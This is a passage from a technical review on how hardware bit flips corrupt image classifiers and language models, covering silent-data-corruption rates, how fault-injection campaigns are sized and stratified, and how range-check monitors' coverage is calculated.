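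The formula leaves out a weak point of practical integer networks, the scale that converts stored integers back into real weights. The software computes each weight as S(w − Z), where w is the stored integer, the scale S is usually a floating-point number, and Z is an integer offset. A whole layer often shares one S and one Z, so a flip in the exponent of S can multiply every weight in the layer by 2¹²⁸. Such flips are rare. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset, five bits in a million belong to S or Z. But a campaign that injects faults only into the weights will never test faults in S or Z.

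Ordinary integer weights can also be critical. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes random flips in the INT8 weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. When a run with many flips ended in collapse, the researchers replayed the flips one at a time and found single flips that could cause the collapse.

### The 2017 study of image networks

In the founding study of how such errors spread, Li and colleagues simulated an accelerator running four image classifiers (ConvNet, AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN) in six number formats. They injected 3,000 random faults per latch, one per run. Their probability of silent data corruption (SDC) includes only critical SDCs.

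In AlexNet, 0.38% of bit flips changed the answer in FP32, and 7.19% did in the wide-range 32-bit fixed-point format. In the narrow-range format, also 32-bit, the rate was 240 times lower than in the wide one, or about 0.03%, because its high bits are worth less. Bit 30, for example, is worth about a million in the wide format and 16 in the narrow one. In CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, flipping bit 30 changed the predicted class in 26.65% of runs with the wide format and 0.22% with the narrow one.

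The fixed-point result differs from the theory of Bacellar and colleagues, which ranks integer and fixed-point formats as far more resilient than floating point, because the two studies measure different things. The theory uses expected squared error, which depends heavily on the largest errors, so a single value of 10³⁸ outweighs everything else. The fixed-point result counts wrong classifications, and a value of a million is already enough to cause one in a network whose activations stay in the hundreds. The wide fixed-point format has 12 bits worth 1,024 or more, counting the sign bit, so a random flip is much more likely to cause an error of that size than in FP32.

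A shorter floating-point format also lowers the probability of silent data corruption (SDC), but the reduction varies by network. In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues report that NiN's SDC probability is 1.62% in FP32 and 0.28% in FP16, while AlexNet's is 0.38% in FP32 and 0.32% in FP16.

### What later layers do to an error

ReLU removes negative errors much better than positive ones. Suppose the correct total is 2. An error of −1,000 gives −998, which ReLU turns into 0, so the error shrinks to 2. An error of +1,000 gives 1,002, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the full error remains. If the correct total is −3, any error smaller than +3 disappears.

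Max pooling also masks some faults, because it forwards only the largest activation in each patch. In a patch with the activations 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, a fault that raises the 0.4 to 0.6 leaves the output at 0.9, but one that raises it to 1,000 makes the output 1,000. In AlexNet with FP16, Li and colleagues found that pooling and ReLU masked 84% of faults before they reached the last layer. Of the faults that did reach it, about 5.5% changed the ranking of the classes.

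Normalisation layers rescale activations using the values around them. AlexNet and CaffeNet have one after each of their first two convolutional layers, and faults in those two convolutional layers rarely changed the class. In both networks, the average distance between faulty and correct activations dropped sharply from the first layer to the second. NiN and ConvNet have no normalisation layers, and their SDC probability was roughly the same across the convolutional layers.

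In language models, normalisation can make a fault worse by spreading it to correct elements. A common version, RMSNorm, divides every element of a vector by the root mean square of the whole vector. In a vector of 4,096 elements, each about 1 in magnitude, a fault that turns one element into 10,000 raises the root mean square from about 1 to about 156. The division then reduces the bad element to about 64, but it also shrinks each of the 4,095 correct elements to less than a hundredth of its proper size.

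In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) saw this effect when they injected errors into two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The fragile matrix multiplications were the ones whose results go into a normalisation layer. For some of the others, the software converts the result back to INT8, which limits how large the error can be.

A fully connected layer spreads an error to all its outputs at once, because each output depends on every input. In the last layer, an error e in one input changes the score of class k by wₖe, where wₖ is the weight between them. "Bird" overtakes "truck" only if

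(w_bird − w_truck) × e > s_truck − s_bird

where s is the correct score. With scores of 9 and 5 and weights of 0.1 and −0.1, the error has to exceed 20. Many errors that reach the last layer are too small to close the gap. There are also no further layers to mask the ones that are large enough, and in all three networks that have fully connected layers, Li and colleagues measured higher SDC probabilities there.

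The effect of depth is less certain. ConvNet, with five layers, was much more fragile than the deeper networks, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to its shallowness. But Bacellar and colleagues favour shallow networks. In their model, every layer multiplies the incoming error by a fixed gain and adds new errors of its own, so more layers mean more faults. The 2017 study injected only one fault per run, so extra layers could only add chances to mask it. ConvNet also differs in having no normalisation, only ten classes, and activations that stay within about ±12, so even a small error can change the ranking.

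### Why reuse multiplies the effect

A convolutional layer slides the same small set of weights across the whole image. A layer that covers 50 by 50 positions uses each weight in 2,500 multiplications per image. A latch fault corrupts the result of one multiplication, and ReLU or pooling may well mask the error. A fault in the weight buffer can corrupt all 2,500 results, and ReLU or pooling is much less likely to mask every one.

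The measurements for Eyeriss with 16-bit fixed-point numbers fit this. In AlexNet, a flip in the weight buffer inside a processing element changed the class 3.17% of the time. A flip in the partial-sum register affects only the next addition, and it changed the class 0.06% of the time. In NiN, flips in the weight buffer changed the class 4.13% of the time, while 3,000 faults in the partial-sum registers produced no critical SDC. In ConvNet, about two thirds of the flips in the weight buffer changed the class.

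### Language models

Huang, Di and Li used LLMFI to test Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B on 13 tasks. They flipped one bit per trial and mostly used FP16. Averaged over the three models, the largest loss of accuracy was 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks where the model writes out a solution. A fault can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the share of answers that changed may be higher than these net losses.

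The effect of a fault depended heavily on when it occurred. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the models averaged 83.71% accuracy without faults. Activation faults lowered this to 82.81% in prefill and 79.47% at the first token, and had no effect later, when the answer was already fixed. Weight faults at the first token lowered accuracy only to 83.12%, because the model processes just one token at that stage and a faulty weight can do little damage.

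For long outputs the comparison reverses, and weight faults reduce accuracy more than activation faults. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, accuracy was 42.43% without faults, 40.18% with activation faults in prefill and 38.23% with weight faults in prefill. An activation fault corrupts one pass through the network and whatever that pass leaves in the key-value cache. A weight fault affects the computation of every new token, and a HumanEval answer can run to 512 tokens. If a bad weight had a 0.01% chance of spoiling any one token, the chance of at least one spoiled token in 512 would be about 5%. A spoiled token then becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow.

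Faults at some tokens change the answer more often than faults at others. In one arithmetic problem, Huang, Di and Li injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. At most steps the answer was nearly always still correct, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect that the tokens at those two steps are ones the calculation depends on, such as numbers, but they did not test this.

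#### Weak parts of the network

A language model is a stack of Transformer blocks. Each block has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a second part, which expands the current token's vector and then compresses it. The compression step is called the down-projection.

Faults in the last three or four blocks reduced accuracy the most. With activation faults at the first token, Phi scored at least 81.26% on a science quiz when the fault was in one of the first 29 blocks and 80.16 to 80.39% when it was in one of the last three, a gap of only one or two points. Huang, Di and Li explain that an error in a late block has too few layers after it to correct it.

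The down-projection stands out more clearly. Faults in the last block's down-projection reduced BoolQ accuracy from 84.00 to 76.78% for Phi, from 82.13 to 72.13% for DeepSeek and from 85.01 to 74.58% for Gemma. Huang, Di and Li argue that compression concentrates an error that expansion would have spread out. Xie and colleagues also found the down-projection fragile, but blame the normalisation that follows it. Unlike compression, normalisation would also explain why the attention output projection, which compresses nothing, was just as fragile in their tests.

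The bit position mattered most. Flipping the top exponent bit in FP16 lowered Phi's BoolQ accuracy to 62.79%, while flipping any other bit left it at 80.46% or higher. Flips did the least damage in quantised integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 but half as many bits in total, so a random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit instead of 1 in 32.

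Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks ("experts") and run only a few of them for each token. In the model that Huang, Di and Li tested, only 20 to 30% of the experts were active, so many of the weight faults hit values that the model never used. Activation faults did about as much harm as in an ordinary model. A fault in the router, which picks the experts, can be severe, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

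### Faults in machine instructions

Chai and colleagues flipped register bits on a real GPU and counted a silent data corruption (SDC) whenever any token differed from the fault-free run. Averaged over their six small models, one fault caused a crash or an SDC in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. Crashes made up most of the increase, and a run that crashes cannot produce a silent error.

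The crash rate depended less on which bit flipped than the SDC rate did. Flips in bits 0 to 12 caused a crash 17% of the time on average, and an SDC less than 1% of the time. The crash rate was not much higher for the upper bits, since a register may hold a memory address, and a change almost anywhere in an address can make it invalid. The SDC rate rose sharply at bit 30, the top exponent bit of an FP32 number, to 23.4% for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2, and was far lower at bit 31, the sign bit. Floating-point instructions accounted for 59% of the SDCs, while integer instructions, which often compute addresses, mainly caused crashes.

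This agrees with the LLMFI results on the most important point, the top exponent bit. Both studies also find weakness near the output. Chai and colleagues measured the highest vulnerability in the final matrix, which turns the model's internal vector into token scores. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the errors that appeared there changed the output. Across the models, the figure was roughly 3 to 6% for the attention and expansion-compression parts, and generally under 2% for normalisation. Xie and colleagues injected errors into the calculations that feed the normalisation, so their results do not contradict its low figure here.

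The studies disagree about early layers. Chai and colleagues found an error rate of almost 30% in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, and Xie and colleagues also rate earlier layers as more vulnerable. Huang, Di and Li held the bit and the position within the block fixed and looked only at the first-token stage, while Chai and colleagues sampled faults from all the instructions in a run. These differences in method could change the ranking of layers, so a team that wants to monitor only a few layers needs measurements from its own model.

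### Visible and plausible errors

Large errors cause many of the critical SDCs and are easy to recognise. In AlexNet with FP16, Li and colleagues found that 80% of the corrupted activations that led to an SDC lay outside the range seen in fault-free runs, compared with 9.67% of those in harmless runs. Range checks rely on this difference, but the other 20% of the harmful values lay within the fault-free range.

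In a narrower number format, that share is larger than a fifth. Multiplying the INT8 weight that changed from 0.5 to 3.7 by an activation of 1.5 makes the total 4.8 too high. Correct values in AlexNet's fourth layer run from about −69 to 146, so the wrong total would almost certainly fall inside that range. Li and colleagues did not test their range-based detector on the two narrow fixed-point formats because errors in them show no strong symptoms.

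A narrower number format can therefore let fewer wrong decisions through undetected, even if a range check catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a million random faults cause 4,000 critical SDCs in a wide format, and the check catches 3,800. Its recall is 95%, and 200 wrong decisions go undetected. In a narrow format, the same number of faults might cause 300 critical SDCs, of which the check catches 120. Recall falls to 40%, but only 180 wrong decisions go undetected.

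Xie and colleagues found that in the more robust parts of OPT-1.3B, a moderate number of medium-sized errors severely degraded the results, while a few very large errors or many tiny ones made little difference.

Language models also fail in both obvious and plausible ways. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped weight bits at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ per bit while models solved competition mathematics and programming problems. At high rates, the output collapsed into meaningless tokens. At low rates, it was mostly fluent and grammatical, but the reasoning contained contradictions or wrong steps. The change was abrupt in programming, where all the corrupted answers were meaningless tokens above a rate of 10⁻⁹.

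Results at the lowest fault rates need some caution. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ weight bits, so at a rate of 10⁻¹² only about one run in nine contains a flip. Some of the faulty reasoning at that rate may therefore be the model's ordinary mistakes. A monitor that reads only the text has the same difficulty distinguishing hardware faults from ordinary mistakes, because a wrong derivation caused by a flipped bit can look just like one the model would produce on working hardware.

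## How a coverage figure is calculated from injections

After a campaign, the team counts the runs that had each outcome, separating those that raised an alarm from those that didn't. A coverage figure is one of these counts divided by another. Teams choose different counts, so two equally good monitors can have very different published figures.

### One campaign, several figures

Suppose a team injects 10,000 faults into an image classifier with a range check, one fault per run, and gets these results:

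| Outcome | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |
| Tolerable SDC | 129 | 471 | 600 |
| Critical SDC | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| DUE (crash, hang or NaN) | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The range check can also correct errors by replacing each out-of-range activation with zero. When the team injects the same faults again with correction switched on, 24 of the 171 critical runs that raised an alarm still give the wrong class. The correction also causes 3 runs that previously gave the right class to give a wrong one. Adding the 9 critical SDCs that raised no alarm brings the total to 36 wrong answers.

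| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall over critical SDCs | 171 / 180 | 95.0% |
| Recall over all SDCs | (129 + 171) / (600 + 180) | 38.5% |
| Share of all injected faults flagged | 500 / 10,000 | 5.0% |
| Share of critical SDCs removed by correction | 1 − 36 / 180 | 80.0% |
| Share of critical SDCs and DUEs detected, if every DUE counts as detected | (171 + 220) / (180 + 220) | 97.8% |
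| Diagnostic coverage | detected dangerous failure rate / total dangerous failure rate | needs failure rates |

Including tolerable SDCs lowers recall from 95.0% to 38.5%, because most of them come from small errors that stay within the bounds. The share of all injected faults that a monitor flags is hard to interpret, because a perfect monitor that flagged only the 180 critical SDCs would score 1.8%, while a useless one that raised an alarm on every run would score 100%.

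The 97.8% figure includes 220 failures counted as detected by the monitor that would have been noticeable without it. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) exclude such failures from recall in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They assume that the system can switch to a fallback or repeat the computation after a DUE, so frequent DUEs reduce its availability but not its safety.

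Precision is usually the share of alarms that are justified. Geissler and colleagues leave out DUEs here too, which gives 171 / (171 + 189) = 47.5% for the invented campaign. Li and colleagues define precision as one minus the ratio of alarms on harmless faults to all injected faults. With this definition, the same campaign scores 1 − 189 / 10,000 = 98.1%, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 100%.

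Neither version of precision predicts what fraction of alarms on the road would be justified, because a campaign injects a fault into every run and real faults are very rare. At 3.2 FIT and 30 images per second, a critical SDC occurs about once in 34 trillion inferences. A monitor that raised a false alarm on only one in a billion fault-free inferences would still produce about 34,000 false alarms for every critical SDC. The team therefore has to measure the false alarm rate separately, on fault-free runs.

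### What counts as an SDC

Li and colleagues tried four criteria for silent data corruption (SDC): a new top class, a new top class from outside the old top five, a confidence shift of more than 10%, and a confidence shift of more than 20%. All four gave similar SDC rates for the networks with 1,000 classes. When a fault changes the top class in such a network, the new class usually comes from outside the old top five, and the confidence usually shifts by more than 20%.

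The SDC rates for ConvNet differed widely between criteria. ConvNet has only ten classes, so a new top class was often already among the top five, and the top-five criterion gave a low rate. The confidence criteria gave high rates because the scores in a small network are sensitive to errors. The set of SDCs used to test a monitor on ConvNet would therefore depend on the criterion. The confidence criteria would include more faults that cause small errors, which a range check would probably miss more often.

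*Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule for classifiers: a fault is unsafe if it changes the top class or shifts its confidence by more than 5%. For an object detector, a fault is unsafe if it changes the number of detected objects or their labels, or moves the box around the top-ranked object by more than 5%. The detector rule can miss a dangerous error. If the faulty network overlooks one pedestrian and reports another where there is none, the number and labels stay the same, so the fault counts as unsafe only if the top-ranked object's box moves by more than 5%.

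Studies also differ in which inputs they count. Li and colleagues compare each faulty run with the golden run, whether or not the golden run was right. Geissler and colleagues count only images that the network classifies correctly without a fault, so they leave out faults that replace one wrong class with another.

Geissler and colleagues also consider how harmful a misclassification could be. They divide the 11 classes of a traffic-camera dataset into vulnerable road users, other road users, and background. They treat a misclassification as critical only if the new class belongs to a less vulnerable group, for example if a pedestrian is classified as background. Fewer than 41% of the SDCs from weight faults and fewer than 78% of those from activation faults were critical. Weight faults mostly changed other classes to "car", which was often not critical, whereas activation faults mostly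 changed them to "background".

#### Tokens and final answers

For a language model, a team can compare every token or only the final answer. Suppose the fault-free answer to an arithmetic problem ends with "The total is 42" and the faulty one with "In total, 42". Chai and colleagues would count an SDC because the tokens differ. Huang, Di and Li would count the answer as correct because they extract the number and compare it with the solution. They judge generated programs by running tests on them, so a program with different variable names can still pass.

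Huang, Di and Li also use "fault coverage" for two different measures. For a method that recomputes the first token, it means the share of harmful trials that the method identifies, which is a form of recall. For a method that adds checksums to selected layers, it means the share of the accuracy loss that the method prevents.

The share of accuracy loss prevented depends on the baseline, as the same study's results for another method show. On BoolQ, Phi scored 84.00% without faults and 79.35% with activation faults at the first token, a loss of 4.65 points. Running the fragile down-projection layers in INT8 raised the score with faults to 81.74% but lowered the fault-free score to 82.93%. The change prevents 51% of the loss if the baseline is the original fault-free score, and 74% if it is the new one, because the remaining loss is then 1.19 points.

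### How many faults to inject

Even a small network has far too many possible faults to test them all routinely. ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 268,000 weights, has 17.2 million possible stuck-at faults in its weights alone (32 bits per weight, each stuck at 0 or 1). Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) tested all of them in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, which took about 37 days. There are even more possible transient faults, because each can also occur at many different moments.

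Teams therefore inject a random sample. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, pointed out that published campaigns never stated how much confidence their samples justified, and proposed a way to calculate the number of injections. The standard formula is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p)))

Here n is the number of faults to inject and N is the number of possible faults. e is the margin of error, so e = 0.01 means plus or minus one percentage point. t is a constant that depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. p is a guess at the share of faults that cause a failure.

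The formula follows from the standard error of a measured share, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The margin of error is t times this standard error. Solving for n gives

n = t²p(1 − p) / e²

This is the sample size for an infinitely large population, and the full formula adjusts it for a finite one. If the team can't estimate p, they use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the result is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604.

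Once the number of possible faults is large, it hardly affects how many injections are needed. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues calculated sample sizes for each layer of LeNet, a small digit-recognition network. A layer with 153,600 possible faults needs 9,039 injections, and one with about 205 million needs 9,604.

*Whose Fault Is It* describes a similar procedure for the chip-level analysis that ISO 26262 requires. Engineers pick random pairs of a signal and a clock cycle, analyse a fault at each pair, and estimate the standard's failure rates and metrics with a margin of error.

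A margin of one percentage point can be too wide to be useful. If 1.8% of faults cause an SDC, that margin allows anything from 0.8% to 2.8%. Narrowing it to a tenth of a point at this rate takes about 68,000 injections.

#### What the formula assumes

The formula treats each injection as an independent trial with the same probability of failure. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues compare this to a checkpoint where police look for drivers without seat belts. If every driver is equally likely to go without a belt, one random sample describes them all. If young drivers are more likely to go without one, police who want to compare age groups need a sample from each group.

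The possible faults in a neural network can be grouped by layer and bit position. A random sample from the whole network gives a sound estimate of the overall failure rate, but its estimate for a single layer can be very poor. For ResNet-20, the formula requires 16,625 injections for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, and only about 27 fall in the first layer. The average margin for individual layers was 1.57 points in ResNet-20 and 3.28 points in MobileNetV2, a larger network.

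Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues then calculated a separate sample for every bit position in every layer. With p = 0.5 throughout, ResNet-20 needed 4.9 million injections. They reduced this to 207,837 by choosing a lower p for bits whose flips change the stored weights less, which gave an average margin of 0.08 points per layer. A monitor with 99% recall across the whole network can still miss half of the harmful faults in one layer, and a single network-wide sample may contain too few faults from that layer to show it.

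### Recall depends on the number of harmful faults

The 9,604 injections give a margin of error of one percentage point for the failure rate, but not for the monitor's recall, because recall is calculated only from the injections that caused critical SDCs. Masked faults and tolerable SDCs are excluded.

Geissler and colleagues measured an SDC rate of 1.8% for single weight faults in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. At that rate, 10,000 injections produce about 180 SDCs. Suppose the monitor catches all 180. The measured recall is 100%, but a monitor with a slightly lower true recall could also have caught them all by luck. If the true recall is R, the probability of catching h harmful faults in a row is Rʰ. The usual lower bound is the value of R at which this probability falls to 5%:

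R = 0.05^(1/h)

The monitor missed nothing, but with h = 180, the bound only supports a claim of at least 98.3% recall with 95% confidence.

The number of injections grows quickly as the claim becomes more ambitious, and a single miss increases it by more than half:

| Recall to support | SDCs needed with no misses | Injections at a 1.8% SDC rate | SDCs needed with one miss | Injections at a 1.8% SDC rate |
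|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 3,300 | 93 | 5,200 |
| 99% | 299 | 16,600 | 473 | 26,300 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 166,000 | about 4,740 | 263,000 |

Quality engineers planning pass-fail tests also have to decide how many units to test. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the example of a company deciding how many music players to shake on a vibration table before it releases a fix.

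The same reasoning applies to monitors that miss some faults. In the invented campaign, the range check caught 171 of 180 critical SDCs, or 95%, but the lower bound, which is the recall that can be claimed, is only about 91%. If a monitor catches 990 of 1,000, the measured recall is 99% and the lower bound is about 98.3%, the same as for 180 out of 180.

Published error ranges can hide this uncertainty. Geissler and colleagues ran a campaign of 10,000 injections ten times and report a recall of 1.0 ± 0.0 for activation faults in ResNet-50. The ± 0.0 means that recall did not vary between repetitions, which is always the case when no repetition contains a miss. At their SDC rate of 1.3%, the ten repetitions produced about 1,300 SDCs, which support a recall of at least 99.8%.

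When the SDC rate is lower, a team needs more injections to collect the same number of SDCs. At the 0.06% rate measured for AlexNet's partial-sum registers in Eyeriss, collecting 299 SDCs would take about half a million injections. Faults in NiN's partial-sum registers caused no SDCs, so a monitor's recall could not be measured by testing it only on those faults.

Campaigns on language models are often small because each run takes longer. The 200 SDCs that Chai and colleagues traced came from 3,000 single faults in each of six models. If a monitor had caught all 200, the result would support a recall of at least 98.5%.

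### Why many images do not replace many faults

A weight fault stays in memory, so it makes sense to test it on many images. Geissler and colleagues tested 500 sets of weight faults on 1,000 images each, for a total of 500,000 inferences. For activation faults, they used a new fault for every image.

In the version with one weight fault per set, the 500,000 inferences are not independent, because runs with the same fault tend to have the same outcome. A flip in the top exponent bit may produce a wrong class on nearly every image, while a flip in the lowest mantissa bit changes none. Once the team has seen the outcome on a few images, the remaining images add little information.

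Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If each of k faults runs on m images, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is about

k × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ measures how similar the outcomes of one fault are across images, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Testing each of 500 faults on the same 1,000 images gives an effective sample size of 500,000 if ρ is 0, about 5,000 if ρ is 0.1, and 500 if ρ is 1.

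The effect on recall can be large. Suppose 1.8% of the weight faults are harmful and each harmful one changes the class on every image. Then 9 of the 500 faults cause all 9,000 SDCs. If the monitor catches all 9,000 and the team treats them as independent, the lower bound on recall is 99.97%. But the SDCs come from only nine different faults, and catching nine out of nine gives a lower bound of 72%.

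To get more harmful faults, Geissler and colleagues flipped only the sign and exponent bits, which raised the rate of silent data corruption (SDC) about fourfold. At that rate, 500 injections would produce about 36 harmful faults, enough to support a coverage figure of 92%. Excluding the mantissa was reasonable for their networks because mantissa flips had caused no SDCs.

A team that tests weight faults on many images also has to decide whether to count faults or inferences. Suppose a fault causes the wrong class on 100 of 1,000 images, and the monitor raises an alarm on 60 of those 100. Recall is 60% if the team counts inferences, but 100% if it counts faults, because the monitor detected the fault at least once. The second figure may be acceptable if a few wrong answers in a row do no harm, but the monitor may have missed the first 40 wrong answers before raising an alarm.

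Using too few images can make the stated margin of error too small. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues injected more than 9,000 faults into most layers, as the formula requires, but ran them on only 37 images for LeNet and 7 for the object detector YOLO. The formula's one-point margin accounts for the choice of faults but not for differences between images, which were large for YOLO. Faults in the first layer were unsafe noticeably more often in a crowded picture of horses than in the other pictures.

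### Stratified sampling and TreeFI

A team can use fewer injections by dividing the possible faults into groups, or strata, whose members behave alike. They sample each group separately and combine the results, weighted by group size. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) groups faults by the value that the bit flip corrupts. This suits floating-point numbers because the effect of a flip depends strongly on the original value.

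TreeFI works in five steps:

1. It runs the network without faults and records a histogram of the values in each layer.
2. For each layer and bit position, it divides the values into intervals within which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It uses a regression tree, a simple model that looks for the best places to split a range. No tree had more than about 15 intervals.
3. It calculates the frequency W of each interval, meaning the share of the layer's values that fall into it.
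4. It gives each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the average size of the change, and uses this score to decide how many faults to inject there.
5. It injects the faults, records how often the top class changes in each interval, and combines the results.

The number of injections n in interval k follows the rule

nₖ ∝ Wₖ √(rₖ(1 − rₖ))

The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability r. It is largest at r = 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict, and zero at r = 0 or 1. TreeFI thus injects more faults into intervals that are common and uncertain. The estimated failure rate for one layer and bit is the weighted sum

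p̂ = Σ Wₖ p̂ₖ

where p̂ₖ is the share of injections in interval k that changed the top class.

An invented example with 1,000 injections shows why the weights matter:

| Interval | Frequency W | Risk score r | Injections | Changed top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 677 | 0 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.50 | 302 | 121 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.98 | 21 | 20 |

The raw share of failures is 141 out of 1,000, or 14.1%. This is too high because interval B received 30% of the injections but contains only 8% of the values. Weighting each interval's failure rate by its share of the values gives 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 121/302 + 0.02 × 20/21, or about 5.1%.

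Bires and colleagues checked TreeFI on ResNet8, an image classifier small enough for exhaustive injection. The exhaustive campaign on activations needed 9.4 million injections. An earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and took 7 hours and 13 minutes, while TreeFI needed 34,934 and took 28 minutes. Both used a target margin of error of one point at 99% confidence, and both stayed within it on average. TreeFI was more accurate in the layers and bits where faults did the most damage.

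TreeFI reduced the number of injections most on DeiT-Small, an image network built from Transformer blocks, where it needed 72.1 times fewer than the earlier method. On average, it needed 44.9 times fewer injections for activation faults and 11.2 times fewer for weight faults. Dividing weights into intervals helps less because weights vary less than activations. There were no exhaustive results to compare with for networks larger than ResNet8. All the tests used single-bit flips in FP32.

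These savings apply to estimating the network's failure rate but not a monitor's recall, because a campaign with fewer injections usually contains fewer SDCs. If 1.8% of injections caused an SDC in both ResNet8 campaigns, the larger one would produce about 13,300 SDCs and the smaller one about 630. If the monitor missed none of them and all SDCs counted equally, the larger campaign would support a recall of 99.98% and the smaller one 99.5%.

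TreeFI allocates injections to estimate the failure rate, not to find missed faults. It makes few injections in an interval where nearly every fault changes the class, because the failure rate there is easy to estimate, but how often the monitor detects those faults may still be uncertain. A campaign designed to measure recall would mostly inject faults that are likely to be both harmful and missed, such as bit flips that produce large values just inside the bounds of a range check.

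The team would also have to weight the recall. Suppose the monitor flags 60 of the 121 harmful faults in interval B and all 20 in interval C. The raw recall is 80 out of 141, or 57%. The weighted recall is the weighted rate of flagged SDCs divided by the weighted rate of all SDCs:

(0.08 × 60/302 + 0.02 × 20/21) / (0.08 × 121/302 + 0.02 × 20/21) = 68%

The raw figure is too low because the campaign injected a disproportionate number of faults into the interval where the monitor performed worst.

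### Weighting by failure rate

Diagnostic coverage requires a further set of weights, because some parts of a chip fail much more often than others. Li and colleagues estimate the failure rate of an accelerator with the equation

FIT = Σ R_raw × S_component × SDC_component

A component contributes R_raw × S × SDC to the failure rate, where R_raw is the rate at which faults occur per megabit, S is the component's size in megabits, and SDC is the probability that a fault in the component changes the top class. The calculation uses an R_raw of 20.49 FIT per megabit, extrapolated from measurements on an older manufacturing process. For example, Eyeriss has a global buffer of 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits. When it runs ConvNet, 69.7% of the faults in this buffer change the top class, so the buffer contributes 20.49 × 6.125 × 0.697 = 87.5 FIT.

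The results for all components, with 16-bit fixed-point numbers, are as follows. The datapath consists of the latches in the multipliers and adders.

| Network | Global buffer | Weight buffers | Image registers | Partial-sum registers | Datapath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 87.47 | 62.74 | 3.57 | 2.82 | 0.84 |
| AlexNet | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| CaffeNet | 0.09 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
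| NiN | 0.04 | 3.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.004 |

In AlexNet, the weight buffers account for 3.00 of about 3.2 FIT, partly because they are much larger than the datapath.

Suppose a monitor for AlexNet catches 99% of the SDCs from the datapath and 50% of those from the weight buffers. The simple average is 74.5%. Weighted by failure rate, the coverage of these two components is

(0.99 × 0.002 + 0.50 × 3.00) / (0.002 + 3.00) = 50.0%

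The excellent result for the datapath makes almost no difference, because the weight buffers cause 1,500 times as many failures.

The same effect appears in Li and colleagues' results for their own range check. The check's average recall across networks, number formats and components was 92.5%. When they weighted the results with the FIT equation, the check reduced the failure rate of Eyeriss by 96% with FP32 (from 8.55 to 0.35 FIT) but by only 70% with FP16 (from 2.63 to 0.79 FIT).

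If R_raw is wrong by the same factor for every component, the total failure rate changes but the coverage does not, because R_raw appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Coverage can change if latches and memory cells fail at different rates per bit. Li and colleagues use one rate for both, and they count only soft errors. To obtain diagnostic coverage as the safety standards define it, a team would also have to include dangerous failures from permanent and intermittent faults, each type with its own rate and measured recall.

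A team can also use each component's share of the failures to decide where to inject faults. In AlexNet, 3.17% of faults in the weight buffers change the predicted class, so about 9,400 injections there yield the 299 SDCs needed to support 99% recall. The partial-sum registers would need about half a million injections, but together with the datapath they cause only 0.25% of the failures. The team can leave both untested, count all their failures as missed, and lose at most 0.25 percentage points of coverage.

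## Range checks and activation monitors

In the AlexNet measurements, most corrupted activations that changed the predicted class lay outside the range seen in fault-free runs. A range check flags such values. Other monitors check the distribution of activations, not only its extremes.

### How a range check works

An engineer prepares the check before the network goes into service, and the software then applies it during every inference:

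1. The engineer runs the network on representative inputs without faults and records the smallest and largest activation in each layer.
2. They may widen these bounds by a margin, so that a normal input slightly outside the recorded range does not raise an alarm.
3. At run time, the software compares each layer's activations with that layer's bounds.
4. If an activation is out of bounds, the software raises an alarm, replaces the value, or does both.

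In AlexNet's first layer, fault-free activations range from about −692 to 663. A range check with a 10% margin sets the bounds at −761 and 729. It detects a fault that turns an activation of 0.5 into 32,768 but misses one that turns 5 into 700, although 700 is larger than any activation in the fault-free runs.

A range check can detect a fault by raising an alarm, or try to correct it by replacing the out-of-range value. After an alarm, the system still has to repeat the computation or switch to a fallback. Replacing the value, usually with the nearest bound or zero, lets the inference continue. If the correct activation is 2, the upper bound is 10 and the faulty value is 1,026, clipping to the bound leaves an error of 8 and zeroing leaves an error of 2. Either error may still change the predicted class, so a fault can be detected without being corrected. Recall measures detection, and the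 fall in the SDC rate measures correction.

### The detector from 2017

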